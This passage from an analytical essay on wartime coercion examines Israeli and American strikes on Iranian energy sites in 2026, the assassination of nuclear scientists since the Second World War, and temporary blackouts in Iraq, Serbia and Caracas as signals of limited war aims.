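An Iranian official who heard all these accounts could not tell whether reopening the strait would have prevented the strike, or whether Israel would have bombed the gas plants anyway to weaken the Guard. The Soufan Center, a New York research group, inferred a wider aim. *Iran hits back at multiple Gulf refineries after Israeli strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) quotes it as saying that Israel was now trying to pressure the government by making civilians' living conditions "intolerable." Correspondent inference theory would predict a similar inference from an attack on the fuel that people use for heating and cooking.

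Iran struck Ras Laffan a few hours later and again the next morning. The target matched the one Israel had hit, since Ras Laffan processes gas from Qatar's side of the same field. But Qatar had not bombed Iran. In 2025 Iran had stopped at a matching reply, firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid. This time it went further, and on March 19 its drones also hit a Saudi refinery on the Red Sea and two refineries in Kuwait. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose as high as $118 a barrel.

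After the strike, Trump promised that Israel would not attack South Pars again and threatened that the United States would blow up the entire field if Iran hit Qatar's gas facilities again. Netanyahu confirmed on March 20 that Trump had asked him to hold off.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then claimed that Iran had used only a "fraction" of its power, out of respect for a request to de-escalate, and would show no restraint if anyone struck its infrastructure again. This was a threat to the Gulf's undamaged plants. The claim of restraint is partly believable, because the Revolutionary Guard had publicly listed five energy sites in three countries and is known to have hit only two of them. But defenders had shot down four of the five missiles in the first attack on Ras Laffan, so some of what Araghchi called restraint may have been the result of air defense.

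### Legality and lasting damage

Human Rights Watch (2026) investigated the attacks on South Pars and Ras Laffan and concluded that both were unlawfully indiscriminate and might be war crimes. The laws of war treat energy sites as civilian unless they support the military. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians exceeds the expected military gain. The organization could not determine how far either site was used for military purposes, and found that neither government had shown such use.

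Israel's argument about missiles may be partly true, since a country that runs mostly on gas will use some of it in its weapons factories. But the same reasoning would make almost any large power source a military target, so much depends on how the military gain compares with the harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch adds that one side's violation does not excuse the other's, which complicates the hope that enemies will find a limit by replying in kind. Schelling would have seen a strike on Ras Laffan alone as a fairly clear reply to the attack on South Pars, but under the laws of war it was a second violation, committed against Qatar, which had not carried out the first.

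*In the War with Iran, Targeting Energy Infrastructure Has Outsized Impact* (Sajjadian and Leber, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that American and Iranian officials both came to see refineries, pipelines and perhaps power plants as fair means of forcing concessions. It objects that these strikes are less precise than they look. The fires of March 7 covered Tehran, a city of more than 10 million people, in toxic smoke, and oil spills spread through waters that several countries share.

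Lasting damage also makes coercion harder, because an attacker can offer to spare only the plants it has not yet destroyed. Qatar's energy minister said that the strikes had knocked out 17 percent of the country's gas exports and that repairs could take up to five years.

Sajjadian and Leber find that one limit, on attacking desalination plants, seemed to hold for a while. Early in the war, a strike hit an Iranian plant, and the United States and Israel denied responsibility. Attacks on plants in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain followed, and Iran also denied responsibility. After that, such attacks largely stopped. Sajjadian and Leber attribute this to a tacit understanding of what would happen if the Gulf states lost the plants, which supply 50 to 100 percent of their drinking water.

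The denials probably helped, since neither side had to defend what it had done or explain why it was stopping. "No desalination plants" is also a clear rule, like "no gas" in the Second World War, whereas "no energy sites" leaves room for argument about whether a military fuel depot counts.

### The power-plant ultimatum

Late on March 21 Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the strait, or the United States would "hit and obliterate" its power plants, "starting with the biggest one first." He was threatening to escalate gradually, as in Rolling Thunder, but with a deadline. According to DW's *Iran's energy sites still on Trump's target list* (2026), the biggest plant provides about 43 percent of Tehran's electricity but only 3 to 4 percent of the country's generating capacity. Destroying it would have been more a demonstration than a way to disable Iran, though people in Tehran might not have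 seen the attack as limited.

Iran threatened to attack energy sites, desalination plants and information technology systems across the region, and data centers in the Gulf did come under attack during the war. On March 23, less than 12 hours before the deadline, Trump postponed the strikes for five days, citing productive talks. Iranian news agencies said there had been no contact. An unnamed source told the Fars agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guard, that Iran's counter-threat had made Trump back down. Oil fell more than 8 percent that day, which suggests he may have had another reason to want a delay.

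Trump kept setting deadlines for Iran. By April 7, it had until 8 p.m. that day, Washington time, to respond, and Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if it refused his terms. American forces had bombed Kharg Island again before dawn that day, and an official said they had again avoided its oil facilities. Defense News' *US hits military targets on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance insisted the strikes were not a change of strategy and said the United States would leave energy targets alone until Iran answered. The two sides agreed on a two-week ceasefire on April 8.

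The timing suggests that the threat had some effect, but Iran conceded less than Trump had demanded, and the strait was still in dispute in June. The United States and Israel had also not held all civilian infrastructure in reserve, which left Trump with less to threaten. Before the ceasefire, American forces had destroyed a major bridge near Tehran that had not yet opened to traffic, and strikes had reportedly hit some power plants.

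### From the June memorandum to the blockade

The truce nearly collapsed in June. After two days of strikes, Trump announced on June 11 that the United States would eventually take Kharg and "assume total control" of Iran's oil and gas markets (Council on Foreign Relations, *Trump Walks Back Threat to Strike a Critical Iranian Oil Hub*, 2026). He called off that night's attack in a later post. The two governments then signed a memorandum with a 60-day ceasefire, and the United States lifted its naval blockade of Iranian ports on June 18. A week later, an Iranian drone hit a container ship, the *Ever Lovely*, and American aircraft struck missile, drone and radar sites in response. Both sides stood down again on June 28 (D'Urso, *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*, 2026).

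This arrangement lasted less than two weeks. In July the United States bombed Iran night after night, and on July 14 it resumed the blockade. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data, an independent monitor, counted at least 21 strikes that hit or damaged Iranian civilian infrastructure that month, including three water sites. An American official denied that the military had intentionally targeted such sites. Kuwait's government said that Iran hit a Kuwaiti power and desalination plant on July 17 and 18. Kuwait gets about 90 percent of its water from desalination, according to Mother Jones' *War's escalation in Iran is an attack on civilians’ basic needs* (2026). The limit on water plants was clear and valuable to both sides, but it depended on each believing that the other was keeping it. Iran accused the United States of cutting off drinking water to 20 villages, and the American denial was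 not enough to restore the understanding.

Trump then tried to set a fixed penalty, writing on July 22 that each time Iran shot at a ship in the strait, the United States would destroy "one bridge or power plant." Such a rule is easy to understand and limits the punishment. But Iran did not accept the limit. *Iran will destroy multiple energy facilities for every bridge, power plant* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, cites a senior Iranian military source who said Iran would destroy several energy sites for each one it lost. There were already reports of damaged power plants and rolling blackouts in southern Iran, so it was also hard to tell which strikes would count as the penalty.

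At the end of July the United States and Israel were preparing large strikes on Iran's energy industry. Fars published a list of oil and gas sites that Iran might hit in return, from Saudi Arabia's Ghawar oil field to Israel's offshore gas. Trump held off on the strikes on August 1 after Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates urged restraint, according to The Indian Express' *US strikes Iranian rocket launchers on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The three Gulf states had the most to lose if Iran carried out its threat.

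After a quiet month, fighting resumed on August 30 with what the American military called a "limited, precise" strike on two rocket launchers. On September 8 the American military said it had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers after missile attacks on a warship, according to Arab News' *US military says it has destroyed 5 Iranian oil tankers* (2026). Iranian media reported explosions on Kharg that day but gave no details. In November, after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump called the war "effectively over", though both sides were still attacking islands in the Gulf and ships were coming under attack almost daily.

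By December 4 the blockade had turned back 163 vessels. Iran said it would keep the strait closed until the United States met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. The Associated Press had reported that week that Netanyahu was close to ordering strikes and held off only after failing to win American support. His office denied the report. The Iranian government was planning two-hour power cuts in the capital and warning of a serious winter gas shortage. Damage to South Pars may have contributed, along with sanctions and the blockade.

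### Why the United States spared Kharg's oil

Trump's statement of March 13 is the best evidence that Kharg's oil terminal was a hostage target. He named the terminal and said what Iran had to do to save it. He repeated the threat several times. On August 30 he reminded Iran of what he could do by posting a video that seemed to show the island "being blown to smithereens". Reuters found that the video was most likely generated by AI, and nobody found any sign of an attack.

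Trump gave a different reason in a July 14 interview. *Trump Spares Iran Oil, Eyes Ground Campaign* (2026) reports that he recalled telling the military to "hit everything but the oil" because of the world economy, and said that an attack on the oil was possible but unlikely. Someone using a threat as leverage would not normally volunteer that he will probably never carry it out. Iran had also violated the condition for months without losing the Kharg terminal, and Israel had left Kharg alone in October 2024 and June 2025, when the strait was open. The oil price therefore explains the restraint better, and Trump seems to have used the threat to get something extra from a decision he would have made anyway.

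The American blockade complicates the view that concern about oil prices protected the Kharg terminal. The blockade was in force for several months of the war, and in November the American military claimed to have stopped more than $30 billion worth of Iranian crude. Once that oil could not reach buyers, destroying the terminal would have removed much less from the market, so if price were the only concern, the terminal should have become less safe. Fear of Iranian retaliation partly explains why it was spared, since Iran had promised to burn the Gulf's oil facilities in return, and that would have raised prices far more than the loss of Kharg. Hopes of seizing the island would also be a reason to keep the terminal intact. In July Trump said he would take the island if American forces first weakened Iran enough.

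Iran's leaders could learn little from any of these motives about whether Washington meant to overthrow them, because a president seeking regime change would also fear a jump in the oil price and might want the terminal for the next government. As in the refinery example, restraint that an unlimited attacker would probably also show should do little to reassure a victim who is already suspicious, and Iranian ministers had good reason to be suspicious after February 28.

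The blockade was more useful to Washington than a ruined terminal would have been. American officials could lift it in return for a concession, as they did in June, and reimpose it when the deal failed. But the blockade gives Iran a reason to bargain only if a deal is available. On December 1, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*, Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and the speaker of Iran's parliament replied that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, no one else would.

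## Killing scientists

Killing scientists, unlike imposing a blockade, cannot be reversed. Since the Second World War, several states have tried to stop an enemy's weapons program by attacking the people who work on it. In June 2025, Israel killed at least 14 Iranian scientists in under two weeks. Targeted states and analysts often take such killings as a sign of larger aims than an attack on the scientists' workplaces would suggest.

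### Why the victim suspects wider aims

One reason to kill scientists is that they are harder to replace than equipment. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* attributes this to tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that no manual fully captures. For example, an engineer with decades of experience knows why centrifuges keep failing, which a diagram of how to connect them doesn't show. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on this knowledge that the world could "uninvent" them if one generation of designers stopped passing it on. An attacker that wanted this result would have to stop experts from teaching as well as from building weapons.

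The list of targets also has no natural end, because any physics student might become a weapons designer. The analyst Pavel Podvig asked of the 2025 killings, "Where do you stop?" With the Osirak reactor, Israel could see that it had destroyed the target.

Killing the people who could rebuild a program suggests that the attacker wants the victim never to have it. This comes close to permanent disarmament, which Clausewitz counted as an unlimited aim. Most weapons scientists are also civilians who live among other civilians. Correspondent inference theory predicts that the neighbors of a professor killed in his apartment will think the attacker wants to hurt people like them.

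The first two reasons conflict. The attacker could stop after killing ten scientists if they were truly irreplaceable, but if the country can train successors, the attacker has to keep killing or settle for a delay. Successors seem to take years to train but do arrive, so the country should worry mainly about whether the attacker will kill them too.

### Peenemünde and Heisenberg

On the night of August 17, 1943, Britain sent 596 bombers to Peenemünde, the research center on the Baltic coast where Germany was developing the V-2 ballistic missile. The crews aimed at the staff's housing as well as the workshops. The raid killed at least 500 enslaved workers and about 180 Germans, including Walter Thiel, whose ideas had been decisive for the V-2's engine.

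Germany moved production into tunnels under a hill in Thuringia, where prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp built the missiles. About 20,000 of the camp's 60,000 inmates died. Most of the leading engineers had survived the raid, and Germany began firing V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944. Historians usually estimate that the raid delayed the missile by a couple of months.

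Germany could learn little about British aims from the attack on the housing, because the Allies had been demanding unconditional surrender since January. The raid shows that a state with unlimited aims may attack scientists, but it does not show that a state with limited aims would spare them.

The Allies also considered killing Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. Tobey (2020), in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recounts that in 1942 scientists on the American bomb project suggested kidnapping him. By December 1944 the suggestion had become a plan to kill him. Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher working for American intelligence, attended Heisenberg's lecture in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket. He was to kill Heisenberg if he heard evidence that a German bomb was close, but he heard none.

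Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Several of the Americans had studied with Heisenberg, yet they overestimated his role. Tobey concludes that an attacker has to predict whose skills a secret program will need next, and that engineers and technicians may matter more than famous physicists. An attacker that cannot tell who matters has a reason to target more people, which will make its aims look wider.

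### German engineers in Egypt

Egypt hired German engineers to build missiles in the early 1960s. In 1962, in Operation Damocles, Israel's Mossad killed Heinz Krug, whose German company bought supplies for the program. It also tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert who had worked on the V-2, and reportedly threatened others. Egypt did not go to war over this. Most of the Germans had left by the late 1960s, but West Germany had also offered many of them work at home, so the threats were only part of the reason they left.

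Israel's aim in this campaign was fairly limited. The engineers were foreign contractors who could resign and go home, so the killings could stop once they left. Jordan and Whitlark report in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* that Mossad allegedly tried a similar approach in 1980, bombing the home and firm of an Italian engineer to warn Europeans against helping Saddam's nuclear project. An Iranian physicist who resigns, by contrast, still lives in Iran and keeps his knowledge, so his resignation is less likely to satisfy an attacker.

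### Secret killings in Iran

Between 2010 and 2020 attackers killed five Iranians connected with the nuclear program and wounded a sixth.

| Date | Scientist | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, physics professor | Killed by a bomb on a motorbike |
| November 29, 2010 | Majid Shahriari, nuclear engineer | Killed by a bomb |
| November 29, 2010 | Fereydoun Abbasi, nuclear engineer | Wounded by a separate bomb |
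| July 23, 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad, engineer | Shot dead |
| January 11, 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, supervisor at Natanz | Killed with his driver by a bomb on their car |
| November 27, 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, head of defense research | Killed by a remote-controlled machine gun |

Iran blamed Israel, and at times the United States and Britain, for the killings. In 2011 all three governments denied involvement. Iran's responses were mild. Its ambassador to the IAEA called the killings a crime against humanity but said Iran "is not going to retaliate." In February 2012 a bomb on an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi wounded a diplomat's wife. Israel blamed Iran, which denied it. Even if Iran was responsible, the attack was a small response to four killings.

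These cases are the best evidence that killing scientists does not always signal unlimited aims. Tobey argues that a state can deny a covert killing more easily than an air raid, so the victim may find it less provocative and have less reason to retaliate. Covert killings also harm far fewer people than air raids. The attackers in Tehran killed four scientists and a driver in two years, fewer than Israel killed in one night when it bombed Syria's reactor. An attacker that wanted only to delay a bomb and avoid a war might well choose this method.

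An attacker that denies the killings, however, cannot say what would make it stop, so it cannot give the assurance that Schelling thought coercion needs. The targeted state may also start to see murder in unrelated deaths. *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an Iranian state channel accused Israel over the death in Nice of the AI researcher Ali Ehsanian, calling it part of a "long-term strategy of scientific decapitation," although the circumstances of the death were not public.

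Iran could also reply without attacking anyone. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and threatening to restrict inspections. Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021. Its lack of military retaliation is therefore weak evidence that it thought the killers' aims were limited. Saddam had likewise responded to the Osirak raid by expanding his nuclear program instead of counterattacking.

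### The open campaign of 2025 and 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel killed nine senior nuclear scientists almost simultaneously. According to Al Majalla, they were asleep at home, and Israel had marked ten for death the previous November. The dead included Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 bombing. Israel announced the killings, and by the end of the war it said at least 14 scientists had died. The total may be higher. According to a Telegraph report relayed in Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, more than 30 researchers died and Israel had a list of about 100.

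Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, tried to define a limit when he told the Associated Press that Israel had killed the men for building a weapon, "not because of the fact that they knew physics" (*Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, carried by Arab News, 2025). He also expected future recruits to think twice. Israeli warnings on social media threatened to kill any scientist who resumed weapons work. A scientist could comply by changing jobs, so the campaign was partly coercive.

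But Iranians could not easily tell where the limit was. Israel also bombed two universities. One of its attacks on June 13 killed the 17-year-old son of the scientist Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber. Sedighi Saber survived that attack but died in another strike days later. A family in that position would find the distinction between physics and weapons hard to believe.

Iran's missile attacks on Israel that month are weak evidence of how it understood the killings, because Israel was also bombing many other targets. Its later measures were more specific and suggest that it expected more killings. According to the Telegraph report, Iran moved most of the surviving scientists into guarded villas and replaced those who taught at universities. Israeli experts told the newspaper that each key scientist had at least one deputy. Iran also hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist it accused of helping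 Israel find his colleagues.

In the 2026 war Israel began killing lower-ranking scientists too. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) describes the funeral in March of Mohammad Reza Kia, a former doctoral student who had published only a few papers. It cites an Israeli security source who said that the targets included laboratories, libraries, archives and "the ranks that could replace them." Targeting replacements leaves no clear limit on who could be killed. But Iran hardly needed this evidence of Israel's aims, since the war had begun with the killing of Khamenei.

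The killings of June 2025 are a more useful test, because Khamenei was still alive. They suggested that Israel wanted to keep Iran from getting a bomb for a long time, but they were weaker evidence that it wanted to overthrow the government. An attacker that expected a friendly government in Tehran within months would have had less need to kill Iran's physicists. But Al Majalla argues that if Israel cannot eliminate Iran's nuclear knowledge, it should eliminate the government that might use it. A failed campaign against scientists may therefore give the attacker a motive for overthrow that it lacked at the start.

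### How much the killings delayed

Tobey thinks that killing scientists can at most delay a nuclear weapons program. Such a program has hundreds of key people, and a country with enough scientists to start one can usually continue after losing several. He thinks the US Army could very likely have replaced General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project.

Jordan and Whitlark, two political scientists, have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists. At least four states targeted scientists working for nine national programs. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that such attacks may delay a program but are unlikely to destroy it, and may increase a government's desire for the bomb. They do not estimate how long a typical delay lasts.

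Israeli officials claim a greater effect. Zarka said the 2025 killings had set Iran back "by quite a number of years", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. A better argument for a long delay is that in a secret program, only a few people may know how all the parts fit together. The Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'* cites an institute's assessment that makes this argument. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that Iran would find replacements but would struggle to make up for the lost experience, and that the full effect was unclear.

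Nobody can separate the effect of killing scientists from the effect of damaging buildings, because Israel and the United States attacked both. The earlier killings are a cleaner test, but American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped its weapons program in 2003, so it is hard to say what those killings delayed. In April 2026, after two rounds of killings and bombing, Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po in Paris still thought that Iran could in theory build a simple bomb within one to two years if the war stopped.

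Killing scientists also makes a nuclear program harder to monitor. IAEA inspectors need to know who works on what and to interview those people, and Tobey warned that a government could refuse on the ground that names help assassins. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency after the June 2025 war, though the bombing of its nuclear sites would have been enough reason to do so. An attacker that knows less about a program will have more trouble confirming that work has stopped, and so has more reason to keep killing.

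### When a weapons scientist is a lawful target

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The dispute is about civilian scientists, because those who belong to the armed forces do not have this protection. *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) says Fakhrizadeh may have belonged to the armed forces.

In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed three conditions for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. Weapons research usually fails the second condition, because the ICRC requires the harm to follow in one causal step, and a weapon has to be manufactured and used by an army after it is designed. But according to a footnote, some experts had doubts about extreme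 cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

Michael Schmitt, who attended the ICRC's meetings, builds on those doubts in *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025). He would ask how critical a person's work is to the use of force, and he argues that merely possessing a nuclear weapon restricts what an enemy's army can do. He leans toward thinking the June 2025 killings were lawful but says he lacks the facts to be sure. The German scholars reply that his is a minority view and that deliberately killing civilian scientists is a war crime. The ICRC's text supports them, but the footnote does not entirely rule out Schmitt's view.

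This dispute is only about wartime. Iran and Israel were not openly at war in 2010, and Tobey doubts that scientists are legitimate targets in peacetime. The secret killings, which provoked the mildest replies, are therefore the hardest to defend legally.

In wartime, a government can also infer something about an attacker's aims from the attacker's legal defense. To justify killing a civilian physicist, the attacker has to argue that the physicist's work could decide the war. The government then has good reason to expect the attacker to kill his successor as well.

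## Cutting electricity temporarily instead of destroying power plants

An attack that cuts a city's electricity without breaking anything in the power system has a reversible effect, meaning the victim can restore power in hours or days without rebuilding. The attacker shows that it can turn the power off and can do so again. It also keeps its leverage, because it can still threaten to destroy the plants. Trump's threat against Iran's power plants in March 2026 had force because most of them were still running.

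The main weakness of target restraint is that ministers seldom notice what the enemy left alone. A short blackout also avoids this problem, because ministers will notice the loss of power and their engineers can soon tell them what is broken.

### What the victim has to see

For a temporary blackout to signal limited aims, power has to return quickly, because after a week without electricity few people will care that the attacker spared the equipment. Engineers also have to find the equipment intact, or the government may conclude that the attacker tried to destroy the grid and failed. Finally, the government has to know that the attacker could have done more damage.

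Suppose a country loses electricity for six hours because an enemy has broken into the grid's computers. If its government has seen no other sign of the enemy's strength, it may decide that six hours is the most the enemy could manage. If enemy bombers had been overhead for a month, the same outage would look like restraint, since everyone would know that the power plants were standing only because the bombers had left them alone.

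In Jervis's terms, the blackout is an index of the attacker's capability, because cutting off a city's power is hard to fake. The decision to avoid lasting damage is only a signal of limited aims, because an attacker seeking conquest might make the same choice, as in the refinery case.

### Iraq, 1991

In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraq to drive its army out of Kuwait. According to an analysis from the Washington Institute, a think tank, American air force planners wanted to damage Iraq's economy only temporarily by hitting parts that Iraqi engineers could easily replace. The first strikes on the grid fit this aim. *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016), a post on the blog Musings on Iraq, recounts that American weapons short-circuited power stations on the first day and caused blackouts. Aircraft then flew 215 sorties against 28 power plants, and the national grid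 was down within a week. But much of what they destroyed, including the generator halls, was very hard to replace.

The Washington Institute attributes the strikes on Iraq's generators to military habit and the planners' fear of underestimating Iraq. According to Musings on Iraq, the coalition's immediate aim was to free Kuwait, but Washington also hoped that the destruction would help bring down Saddam Hussein. An officer who played a central role in the air campaign said that strategic bombing strikes "all those things that allow a nation to sustain itself", according to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum. Both explanations are probably right, since habit can explain why pilots hit the generators and the hope of overthrow can explain why Washington did not move quickly to stop them.

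An Iraqi minister could not have known about the gentler plan. In February an Iraqi engineer told Reuters that Baghdad would need at least a year to restore full power (*Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*, Los Angeles Times). The engineer also said the raids had destroyed all ten of the city's substations, a claim nobody could confirm.

Most of the harm to civilians came after the bombing. The International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) reports a survey by 87 researchers who visited Iraq's thirty largest cities that August and September. The archive of CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq, quotes the team's finding that water and sewage systems failed mainly because of a lack of spare parts and chlorine and an erratic supply of electricity, with direct damage only a minor reason. Without power, treatment plants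 in Baghdad and the south stopped working, and raw sewage ran into the rivers. In 1992 members of the team estimated that the war and the sanctions together had caused more than 46,900 additional child deaths in the first eight months of 1991.

The sanctions matter because repairing a power system depends on spare parts. IPPNW (2023), an international federation of physicians, points out that the sanctions made it harder to restore electricity, water and health services. The governments that bombed the grid also supported the embargo, so even damage that planners considered temporary could last for years.

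Human Rights Watch's *Needless Deaths in the Gulf War* (1991) quoted a Red Cross official in Baghdad who was sure that "no Pentagon planner calculated the impact" that losing power would have on drinking water. The political scientist Norman Finkelstein objected that the official gave no evidence for this, and that the report's own findings made it hard to believe. His objection is reasonable, since anyone who studies a city's grid will find water pumps on it. But a planner who knew about the pumps might still have expected the power to be off for days rather than months.

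### Serbia, 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, to make President Slobodan Milosevic withdraw his forces from Kosovo, a Serbian province where they were expelling ethnic Albanians. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air war, would have preferred a heavy opening. "I'd have turned the lights out" in Belgrade on the first night, he said later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War*. NATO waited almost six weeks to cut the city's power.

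Late on May 2, NATO aircraft scattered conductive filaments over Serbia's grid, causing short circuits that cut power to about 70 percent of Serbia. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the attack did no permanent damage and temporarily shut down Serbian military computers and air defenses. The next day NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said that "NATO has its finger on the light switch in Yugoslavia now" and could turn the power off whenever it wanted. He also implied that NATO had chosen not to cause worse damage.

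On May 22, NATO switched to high explosives and attacked the grid for three nights. Officials said they meant to shut it down more completely and for longer than before.

| | May 2 | May 22 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Serbia without power | About 70 percent | About 80 percent, by an American estimate |
| Damage | Short circuits, no permanent damage | Explosive damage that could take weeks to repair |
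| Recovery | About 16 hours for most of Serbia | About 30 percent of Belgrade by the evening of May 24 |
| NATO's public line | It could turn the power off at will | The attacks were meant to disrupt the army in Kosovo, not to target civilians |

The figures for the second attack come mostly from Bennett and Coll's Washington Post report, *NATO Warplanes Jolt Yugoslav Power Grid* (1999), and those for recovery from the Los Angeles Times' *Lack of Water, Power Disrupt Life in Belgrade*. The Irish Times' *War Briefing* reported that NATO had stopped saying which weapons it was using against power stations. NATO thereby lost the main advantage of the first attack, which was that Serbia's government could tell from NATO's statements that the damage was temporary.

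The government in Belgrade noticed the change. An appeal to its former foreign partners in the energy industry, published by the state site Serbia Info (1999), distinguished the early breakdowns, caused by a new weapon, from the destruction of the previous few days. Some Serbs were less inclined to see the first blackout as restraint. Belgrade's deputy mayor, Milan Bozic, took its message to be "we'll kill you slowly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Russian's Visit, Clinton Firm on Kosovo*. A doctor in a long bread line said NATO was trying to provoke a riot. She may have been partly right about the later attacks, since Bennett and Coll thought alliance leaders also wanted to turn the public against Milosevic.

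On June 2, Finland's president, Martti Ahtisaari, read Milosevic NATO's terms and told him that the bombing would continue if he refused. Milosevic asked Ahtisaari and the Russian envoy whether accepting would stop the bombing, and both said yes. He accepted on June 3. By then Belgrade was receiving about 6 percent of its normal power. His officials later said they had expected NATO to destroy the remaining bridges and the entire power industry. They had an incentive to exaggerate, because a threat of annihilation made the loss of Kosovo easier to excuse. Still, Milosevic received both the threat and the assurance that Schelling thought coercion needs.

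The temporary blackouts probably did little to make Milosevic concede. He held out for a month after the first one and gave in only after NATO had done heavy damage and Russia had endorsed NATO's terms. The first blackout may have made him take later threats more seriously, but he made no concession in the three weeks before the second attack, and NATO evidently did not think the threat of more short blackouts was enough.

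### Caracas, January 2026

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of Caracas lost power during the raid. Trump said afterward that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off" because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Caine said that the military's cyber and space commands had helped clear a path for the aircraft. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, recorded a loss of connectivity in parts of the city that matched the power cuts, according to IT-Online's *Cyberattack probably took out Caracas power* (2026).

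The New York Times later reported that American officials, speaking anonymously, had confirmed a cyberattack. *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela*, an account of that report in the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, says that the Pentagon had made sure power could return quickly. Most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but neighborhoods near the base where Maduro was captured went without it for up to 36 hours. The Times found no deaths or serious medical emergencies linked to the blackout. The city was lucky that most people were asleep and that years of power failures had led most hospitals to buy generators.

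The blackout is well established, and an American role is very likely, because the president and his top general both claimed one in public. It is less certain that the operation caused no physical damage. The officials who described it had reason to present it as precise and humane. Venezuela's state power company listed particular substations and lines that were affected, according to *El ciberespacio como campo de batalla* (2026), a partisan Cuban account published by Cubaperiodistas. If bombs or gunfire damaged some of that equipment, repairs would explain the 36 hours better than a cyberattack alone. Venezuela's grid also often failed on its own, though experts cited by Axios, according to Cubaperiodistas, thought this cut was too sudden and too localized to be an ordinary failure.

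The power cut in Caracas was mostly reversible, but it was not a signal of limited aims, because its purpose was to help American helicopters get in unseen and remove the head of state. A government that had studied that operation and then lost power on a quiet night would have good reason to expect a similar raid.

### A blackout in the first hours

A government whose electricity has been cut cannot tell that the outage is temporary until power returns. Until then, an attack meant as a warning looks much like the start of an invasion.

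A variation on the refinery arithmetic shows how the fear of invasion rises and falls. Suppose ministers think there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy will invade tonight. An enemy that meant to invade would cut the power first nine times in ten, and one that did not would cut it as a warning three times in ten. When the lights go out, the chance of invasion rises to 25 percent. If an invading enemy would arrive by dawn four times in five, and dawn comes without an invasion, the chance falls to about 6 percent. The ministers are most afraid in the hours before dawn, when they cannot yet tell whether an invasion is coming, and a general who fears losing his missiles will ask permission to fire them then.

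A blackout can make the victim more afraid of a larger attack by interrupting military communications or radar. Israel seems to have avoided this problem near Isfahan in April 2024 by leaving Iran's search radars working. An attacker planning a blackout could send a message first, as Iran did before it fired at Al Udeid. The message could say that the power will go out for a few hours and that nothing else will follow. But a warning may let the victim prevent the blackout, and the victim has to believe it.

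A cyberattack adds another difficulty, because a grid operator that discovers how the attacker got in may be able to block that route. The attacker may therefore be able to use the method only once, so it has reason to save it for something more important than a message, such as a raid. This makes a sudden blackout even more alarming.

### Harm during short outages, and after many of them

Hospitals and water systems begin to fail long before a grid is beyond repair. During the blackout of May 2, Serbian hospitals ran on generators, and many canceled all but emergency operations. Ten of Belgrade's twelve largest bakeries baked no bread overnight. Engineers restored nearly half of the capital's power and water by noon the next day, but the grid failed again because people turned on too many ovens and water heaters. Many people spent a second night in the dark, according to the Deseret News'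 *U.S. fighter downs a MiG-29*. So even a grid with no permanent damage may not recover as smoothly as the attacker expects.

The longer outage later that month was much worse. Belgrade's water reserves fell below 10 percent, and hospital staff carried water in buckets and soft-drink bottles. A doctor who treated children with cerebral palsy recorded four epileptic seizures while the electronic monitors that help him choose medication were off.

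A series of short blackouts can do as much harm as one long one, both to a city and to anything else that needs power around the clock, such as an AI data center. Cutting a city's power for 16 hours once a month leaves it without electricity about 2 percent of the time, but doing so every day leaves it without electricity two thirds of the time, even though each cut is reversible. Reservoirs and generator fuel run down when each outage begins before the city has recovered from the last.

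Quick recovery can also send a message the attacker did not intend. In late May, Serb and Albanian linemen in Kosovo were repairing severed cables together, often under bombardment. In the Los Angeles Times article *Ethnic Albanians, Serbs Work Together in Power Struggle*, one of them called each repair "a victory that boosts our morale". Crews who restore power can easily see it as proof of their own skill and courage and overlook the enemy's restraint.

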